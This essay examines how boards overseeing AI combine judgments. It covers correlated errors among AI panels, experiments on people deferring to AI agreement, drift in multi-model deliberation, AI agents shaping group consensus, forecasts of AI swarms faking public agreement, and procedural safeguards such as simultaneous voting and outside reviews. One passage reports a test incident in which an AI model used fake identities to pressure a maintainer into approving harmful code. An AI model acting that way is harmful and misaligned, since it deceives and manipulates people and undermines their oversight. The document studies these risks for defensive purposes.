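Workers with three AIs were more accurate than workers with one on incomes (74% against 71%) and on dates (68% against 64%), but not clearly on reoffending. Workers with five AIs were not reliably more accurate than workers with one on any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, and it doesn't establish that three is the best number.

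Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers panels of three, in cases where a worker's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a correct answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
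| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong about an income, workers who had the right answer gave it up about four times in five. One dissenting AI was enough to make most of them keep it, although the dissenter was no more accurate overall than the other two. Deferring more to a unanimous panel still makes sense if it is right more often than a divided one.

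With five AIs, one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dates. A three-to-two split made workers less confident, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. Another 88 workers, advised by panels of three AIs with human names, faces and a conversational style, relied on the AIs about as much as the others did.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe an earlier study in which people discussed social issues with several AI agents. The participants saw AI as a tool for computing or searching, and agreement among the agents did not make a view seem more reliable to them. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that their own results differ because their tasks had right answers, while the social issues did not. If so, overseers who ask several AIs whether a safety test is sound will probably behave more like the workers who predicted incomes.

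The participants' habit in the earlier study was the safer one if all the agents ran on one model. But they could still be influenced, because groups of AI characters can also sway people through a sense of belonging.

### How much agreement between models is worth

Copies of one model share the same training, so a gap in that training leads all of them to the same mistake. A model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary. Asking several copies helps catch random slips, but errors from training will recur. Giving the copies different names or job titles makes them look more independent without making them so. A persuader who uses them is much like one who repeats one source's information in many reports.

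Different models share fewer errors, but they still share some. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.21 among AI judges. At that correlation, if each judge is wrong 30% of the time, a second judge is wrong in about 45% of the cases where the first is wrong. Any number of such judges would be equivalent to at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent ones. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two. Judges might share more or fewer errors on questions about whether an AI system is safe.

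Suppose a board asks several AIs a yes-or-no question. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each AI is right 70% of the time. The table shows how likely the AIs are to be right if they all agree.

| How the AIs' errors are related | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93% | 99% |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 86% | 91% |
| Copies that always give the same answer | 70% | 70% |

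The middle row uses a beta-binomial model, in which the AIs' errors overlap because some questions are harder for all of them. Under this model, the doubt that remains after five AIs agree is about six times as large as it would be if their errors were independent. If the AIs are copies of one another, the board learns nothing from the last four.

Copying an AI also increases its influence when members average opinions. Suppose one AI joins a fully connected board of five people, and everyone treats it as a sixth colleague. Its influence weight is one sixth, the same as each person's. If three copies join instead, their combined weight is three eighths, and each person's weight falls to one eighth. Three eighths is almost as much as the chair has on a chair-centred board.

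### AI panels that leave their starting range

A board might also read only the outcome of a discussion among several AIs. Under the averaging rule, such a panel could never end up more confident than its most confident member was at the start. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that real panels sometimes exceed this limit.

Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and give probabilities for the most likely diseases. In each of five more rounds, every copy was given its own previous answer and one other copy's, then answered again. They ran this experiment 30 times with each of three models and tracked the probability that the copies assigned to the correct disease.

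This probability left its starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The three copies had started with nearly identical opinions, so averaging those opinions would have barely changed them.

Pokharel and Dantu explain the movement by adding a hidden anchor to the averaging rule. In each round,

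new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β is the strength of the anchor's. The anchor is an opinion towards which the model drifts whatever its neighbour says. If it is the same as the model's starting opinion, the formula becomes Friedkin and Johnsen's anchoring rule, and the panel can't leave its starting range. The estimated strength of the anchor was about 0.35 for all three models. They differed in where the anchor was, and only Llama's was usually far outside the starting range.

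For example, suppose three copies all start at 0.60, with an anchor of 0.95 and β equal to 0.34. Over five rounds they move to 0.72, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91. The copies agree throughout, so the neighbour's term is always zero, and in the model each copy would have reached 0.91 without any discussion. A board that saw only the final figure might think the AIs had become more confident by testing each other's arguments.

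A Bayesian group that combines independent readings can become more confident than any of its members was, so ending up outside the starting range isn't always a mistake. But copies of one model that look at the same symptoms have no independent readings to combine. They may still notice something on a second look, but Llama, which moved the most, settled on the correct disease in only 43% of its panels' runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

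The evidence for the hidden anchor is weaker than the evidence for the movement. Anchors estimated from some runs predicted other runs clearly better than averaging did for only one model, Llama, so Pokharel and Dantu describe the anchor as close to a single-model finding. For gpt-oss, using the anchors made the predictions much worse. The choice of threshold also matters, since all three models left the starting range by at least 0.02, a trivial amount, in about three quarters of runs. The researchers tracked only the correct disease, so their figures don't show how often a panel becomes overconfident in a wrong one. A board that receives the result of an AI discussion can at least ask for the answers the AIs gave before the discussion.

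### People and AI agents in one group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that took part in groups as ordinary members. Each group had 24 members, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. In each of 40 rounds, every member met a random partner. Both described the same abstract shape in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The human participants, recruited at Chinese universities, earned more when the sentences were more similar. They knew any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

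| Agents among the 24 members | Similarity of final descriptions | Who adapted more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | Agents, though this could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | People |

Three agents seemed to help the people agree, while eight or twelve made agreement harder. With eighteen agents, the group agreed about as well as with three, but mostly because the people had moved towards the agents' descriptions.

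It took fewer agents to spread the agents' words than to spread their ideas. Chen and colleagues looked at who had used the surviving words soon after they first appeared, and adjusted for the number of agents and people. On their scale, 50% means an agent and a person contributed equally. With eight agents, the agents scored 61% for words, so each agent contributed roughly one and a half times as much as each person. They scored about 36% for the underlying ideas, such as whether the shape is an animal or a set of triangles. The score for ideas overtook the score for words with twelve agents and reached 100% with eighteen.

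The final descriptions also became more abstract. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Comparisons with real animals or objects almost disappeared.

The agents had this influence without planning to coordinate. Even before the members had seen each other's sentences, the agents' descriptions were far more alike than the people's, as one would expect from copies of one model. The agents also changed their wording less than the people did in the early rounds. Anyone who met several agents therefore kept seeing roughly the same description and could easily have taken it for the group's emerging view.

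Chen and colleagues then changed the agents' instructions in groups of eight. The ratio of the agents' score for ideas to their score for words was normally 0.60.

| Agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Ideas score divided by words score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 10% lower | 1.30 |
| Told to imitate their partner | No clear change | 0.34 |
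| Usual instructions, smaller model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Persistent agents gained influence over the ideas, but the group agreed less. These agents resemble firm members, although they did not persuade everyone within 40 rounds. Accommodating agents lost influence over the ideas. The smaller model couldn't keep its wording consistent from round to round, which apparently left the people free to agree among themselves.

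These results are less secure than their small margins of error suggest. The numbers of participants imply that Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition. Members of a group influence each other, so one catchy description in an early round could change the result for all 24. The fall and recovery in agreement might look different in another set of groups. The game also paid people to match their partners and had no right answer, so the players lacked the good reasons overseers have to resist agreement.

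Players were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a partner's description when they thought the partner was an AI. This reluctance reversed in the group with eighteen agents, but that group had only six people. Those six also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did, so they had converged on wording they didn't much like. Chen and colleagues argue that hiding which participants are AIs removes a useful protection. This is a reason for a board to label every AI contribution, including text a colleague has pasted from a chatbot.

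### Watching an AI change its mind

An AI can also join a conversation as another listener to be persuaded alongside a person. In Sasaki and Inaba's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to persuade 480 people to eat more regular or balanced meals. For three quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu took part and expressed doubts. In some conversations, Yuu accepted the advice in the third of five turns, and in others it never did. Some people had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

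Sasaki and Inaba measured the difference between people's eating habits before the conversation and their intentions afterwards, on a five-point scale. The table compares each version with the one that had no second AI.

| Second AI | Extra change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Persuaded, after a friendly chat | +0.27, could be chance |
| Persuaded, no chat | −0.16, could be chance |
| Never persuaded, after a friendly chat | −0.36 |

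After a friendly chat, people changed their attitude 0.63 points more if Yuu gave in than if it held out. But a Yuu that gave in had no reliable effect compared with having no second AI. People's acceptance of the advice jumped in the third turn, when Yuu gave in, but in the first two turns it had been lower than among people alone with the persuader. Much of the jump may therefore have come from removing doubts that Yuu had raised.

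The clearest result is that people are harder to persuade when an AI stays sceptical. This fits the panels of three and five, where one dissenting AI helped people keep their own answers. An AI that stays sceptical protects a board from a misleading briefing but also makes the board slower to accept a sound one, and the advice in this experiment was sound. If one company supplies both the AI that makes its case and the AI that doubts it, the company decides when the doubts end. Overseers should therefore give little weight to a demonstration in which a vendor's second AI starts out critical and is then persuaded.

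### Forecasts of synthetic consensus

The number of AI voices can be much larger on public platforms, where readers often can't tell which accounts belong to people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about swarms of AI agents that would keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal in varied styles, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. They expect that such swarms could create a "synthetic consensus". The same claim would appear in many separate communities, other accounts in the swarm would endorse it, and readers would take the apparent agreement of their peers as evidence.

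Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the routes to harm "conditional claims" and expect them to depend on how platforms are designed and how they make money. The evidence they give covers parts of the process:

- Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments.
- Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
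- The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

None of these cases involved a swarm that changed public opinion by faking broad agreement. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand, gives some reason to doubt that a swarm would succeed. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. That would make posting cheaper, but a swarm would still have to reach people outside the small group who see most of the material.

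Chen and colleagues see their experiment as evidence about when AI agents can create an appearance of grassroots agreement. It only partly supports the forecast. It shows that similar agents can shift a group without any single message being especially persuasive, but their ideas took over completely only when they made up three quarters of a group whose members earned money by agreeing.

If several companies' models learn from the same articles planted by the "Pravda" network, they may repeat the same falsehood, and a board of overseers that checks one model's answer against another's will find that they agree.

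A swarm can't easily join a company board, because the members know each other. A regulator that invites public comments on an AI system is more vulnerable, especially if it counts how many comments support each side. Schroeder and colleagues propose monitoring for accounts that act together more than chance would explain, and requiring stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person. They expect attackers to adapt, and their main aim is to make manipulation more expensive. They warn that strict identity checks would shut out people without documents and endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, so they suggest letting verified users post anonymously.

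In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI model used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve harmful code, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards for the test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also states. One case under these unusual conditions can't show how often a model would do this elsewhere, but an AI persuader has now invented its own supporters at least once. The maintainer could judge the code directly, and the number of accounts recommending it didn't change how harmful it was.

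## Rules that keep overseers' judgments separate

Unlike the software maintainer in AISI's test, most overseers depend on colleagues and documents for information, so some institutions require people to form at least one judgment without relying on anyone else's.

### Two people checking one match

The EU's AI Act requires separate human checks when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. According to paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on the identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

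The requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

No organisation has to follow the rule yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

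The rule guards against one careless or captured person confirming a false match. Suppose the system proposes a wrong match that each checker would confirm 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will confirm it only 4% of the time. But both look at the same two pictures and probably at the same confidence score, so a close lookalike may well fool both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will confirm the wrong match 12% of the time. If the second checker just trusts the first, the figure is 20%, the same as with one checker.

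The law requires separate checks but doesn't require the checkers to use separate evidence. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. An operator who has just seen the system report a match can hardly judge it independently. An organisation could go beyond this minimum by hiding the score and the first checker's answer from the second checker, or by giving the second checker a different photograph of the suspect.

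Signatures in a log can't show whether the checks were independent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. One such experiment could be to mix 200 known false matches into the checkers' normal work. If each checker wrongly confirms 40 of them, both should wrongly confirm about 8 of the same matches when their errors are independent, and about 24 when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

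### Voting at the same moment

Committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on difficult drug and device approvals used to vote one member at a time. The chair picked someone to announce and explain a vote, then moved on to the next person. Since 1 August 2007, members have voted at the same time, usually with electronic buttons, and explained their votes only after the count.

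The FDA wanted to stop later voters from following earlier ones. In the model, five overseers each have a reading that is right 60% of the time. When they vote in turn, they are unanimous in 76% of cases and their majority is right in 63%. When they vote simultaneously, they are unanimous in only 9% of cases, but their majority is right in 68%.

The change at the FDA was in the same direction but much smaller. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the switch and 26% after it. After adjustment for differences in products, questions and committee members, the share fell from 45% to 32%. Real members usually spend most of a day discussing the evidence before they vote, and the model leaves out this discussion.

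*Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018) uses more than ten thousand individual votes, from before and after the committees stopped voting in turn, to separate herding from ordinary agreement. Another version of the work, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimates that around half of the panellists would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only 9% of the votes cast in turn actually went against the voter's own assessment. The two figures are compatible because panellists who are willing to follow the others don't need to when they already agree.

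Herding may not be the main reason unanimity fell. *Incentivizing Information Exchange* attributes about half of the fall to broader discussions before the vote. Members who won't hear one another's reasons during the vote have more need to ask for them beforehand. The share of questions that named another committee member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. However, the paper measures breadth rather indirectly, as the spread of meanings among the words in each transcript along a hundred dimensions. That spread increased by only about 3% on average, and it shrank slightly along the five most important dimensions.

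Drugs that committees recommended after the switch and the FDA then approved also had fewer problems later. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| What happened after approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug received its first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
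| Drug's existing boxed warning became stronger | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the switch and 67% before, so they hadn't simply become stricter. But problems with newer drugs have had less time to emerge. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. They estimated that the rate of these warnings fell by 94%, which seems far too much for a change in voting procedure alone to explain. All the committees switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and in September 2007 Congress also gave the FDA new powers over drug safety through the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The results for unanimity held when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. The evidence that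 simultaneous voting changes how committees behave is therefore quite good, and stronger than the evidence that it makes drugs safer.

The FDA follows 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of those with only a majority, so it matters whether a unanimous vote is genuine. Voting simultaneously can't remove the influence members had on each other during the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* reports that on the FDA's panel for heart devices, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. If members were simply herding, late speakers would follow the majority and be less likely to end up in the minority. Perhaps early speakers decide which issues the others take seriously.

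The FDA also kept the votes public. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) links this partly to suspicions of collusion between experts and the drug industry. A secret ballot would protect members from pressure, but it would also hide a member who votes to serve the industry. Publishing each member's vote after the count avoids herding within that ballot and leaves a record others can check.

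### Outside reviewers and withheld evidence

FDA committee members receive briefing material from both the agency and the manufacturer, so they don't have to rely only on the company's account, which may be slanted. People who oversee AI companies often have no comparable second source, and outside review is meant to provide one.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report concluding that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the report's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently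 ruling out misalignment".

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. A board that read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring even if every member had reasoned perfectly, because combining opinions cannot supply evidence that nobody in the group has seen.

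Jurkovic and colleagues still worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because readers would never see a review that a company had blocked. The veto therefore weakens a favourable review as evidence more than it weakens a critical one like this.

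METR had much more access for two reviews that it published on 5 November, but less freedom to publish what it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where evidence is missing.

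The other November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report put the central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The small difference in wording matters because an overseer who saw only the public statement might decide to wait, when the private one would probably have led them to ask for another meeting.

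Critics doubt that such reviewers are separate enough from the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, its access depends on Anthropic's permission, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself discloses these ties and says that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Its reviews have still been fairly critical, so the ties haven't stopped it from disagreeing with Anthropic. Its lack of authority is harder to answer, since METR can tell overseers that a report is inadequate but can't make the company act.

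Using more reviewers would reduce dependence on any one of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their opinions will be independent only if each reviewer chooses its own evidence and reaches its conclusions before seeing the others'. Since METR reviews both companies, a blind spot in its methods could mislead the overseers of both.

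### Who briefs the companies' own overseers

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on releasing new models, as the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技 reports in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. These briefings therefore come from people who want the models released.

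The committee does have some distance from the company. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the 11 directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's briefings don't meet that standard, because outsiders can't read them.

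Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. In January 2026, when a new trustee joined, Anthropic said that the trust selects members of the company's board and advises the board and leadership. So it influences releases mainly through the directors it picks. The trustees choose their own successors but consult the company first.

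The trust can also demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It had not used that power by the time of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic itself arranged METR's reviews.

Neither company publishes its overseers' briefing papers or minutes, so outsiders don't know who selects the trustees' material, whether members of either body see raw test results or only summaries, or whether anyone writes down a view before the discussion. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how independent the five trustees' judgments are. The FDA's practice of adding a second briefing from its own staff would be fairly easy to copy. OpenAI's embedded reviewers could write one, provided they gave it directly to the committee rather than through management.

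### What members lose by not talking

Keeping judgments separate has a drawback when each member knows something the others don't. Suppose a system starts out equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each favourable fact multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5 while each unfavourable fact divides them by 1.5. All five board members know the same four favourable facts, and each also knows one unfavourable fact that nobody else knows.

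Each member has three more favourable facts than unfavourable ones, so each puts the probability of safety at 0.77. If they vote without talking, they approve the system unanimously. But together they know four favourable facts and five unfavourable ones, so the right probability is 0.40. Equal influence weights don't help, because the average of five estimates of 0.77 is 0.77.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 with an experiment in which groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers scattered that candidate's strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter did, even though each group still had all the information between them. These groups mostly discussed what everyone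 already knew. The job-candidate task in which an AI facilitator helped groups of three derives from this experiment.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012), combined 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups in total. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of their private facts did better.

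These results show that conversation often fails to bring out private facts, but not that groups would do better without it, since members who never talk can't pool those facts at all. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) finds that deliberation makes decisions on the FDA's committees significantly more accurate. Members who don't talk are also easier to play off against each other, as the OpenAI directors reportedly found when they compared notes. It is therefore better to keep members' judgments separate for a while than to stop members from talking.

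### Private judgments first, then discussion

In a common compromise, each member writes down a judgment before the meeting, with the main reasons and their sources. The board then discusses the evidence, and its members vote simultaneously. Averaging opinions more coarsely, or using several AI aggregators instead of one, could also limit how far one opinion spreads, but neither gives the board a record of what its members thought beforehand.

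On the chair-centred board, such a record would stop the chair's opinion from counting twice, because everyone would read all five starting estimates at once instead of hearing them through the chair.

Written estimates can also reveal a hidden profile. In the earlier example, the four favourable facts alone would justify a probability of 0.84. A member who writes 0.77 must know something unfavourable, and a colleague who notices the gap can ask what that is. A vote to approve would have hidden the gap. Real evidence is never this tidy, but a cautious estimate alongside a very favourable file is still a good reason to ask.

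There is little direct evidence that writing judgments down first helps. In the decentralised groups of forty that estimated calories and sweets, and in the groups of five in Buenos Aires, people answered alone before hearing anyone else, and the results were good. But neither experiment included groups that skipped the private answer, so we can't tell how much it contributed. The FDA's committees instead discuss the evidence first and make their formal judgment afterwards.

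People may also defend an opinion more stubbornly once they have written it down. They may pay less attention to the facts if they hear each other's opinions at the start, as Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in hidden-profile experiments published in 2010. The board can reduce the second problem by keeping the estimates sealed until members have gone through the facts. *Incentivizing Information Exchange* gives similar advice for committees: "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". A sealed estimate might also be easier to abandon, since nobody has seen it yet, though this is a guess.

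Recording the source of each claim addresses a different weakness, counting one source several times. The evidence is mixed. Enke and Zimmermann's participants made much smaller errors after a hint to think about what the intermediaries had done. But in Yousif and colleagues' study, asking readers to name the sources of several articles hardly changed how much they trusted a claim that rested on one expert. A list of sources at the back of the file may therefore do little good. A secretary would probably help more by arranging the file by source, so that five documents about one test run appear as a single entry.

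Records of this kind may also silence employees who would quietly warn a director about a dangerous release but don't want their names in the file. A lawyer could keep the names private and label the claims "source A" and "source B", which would still show when several claims came from the same person. For Sutskever's 52-page memo, the labels would have shown the directors that most of the screenshots came from one person, without revealing who it was or whether the screenshots gave a fair picture.

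Separate judgments also give false comfort if all the members have read the same slanted briefing. The board can give its members different evidence to read, but this deliberately creates a hidden profile, and a member who misreads a document may be the only one who has seen it. Assigning two readers to each document is a reasonable compromise. A board of five has ten possible pairs, so with ten test reports, each pair can read a different one. Every member then reads four reports instead of ten, and if a member misreports a result, a colleague who read the same report can notice.
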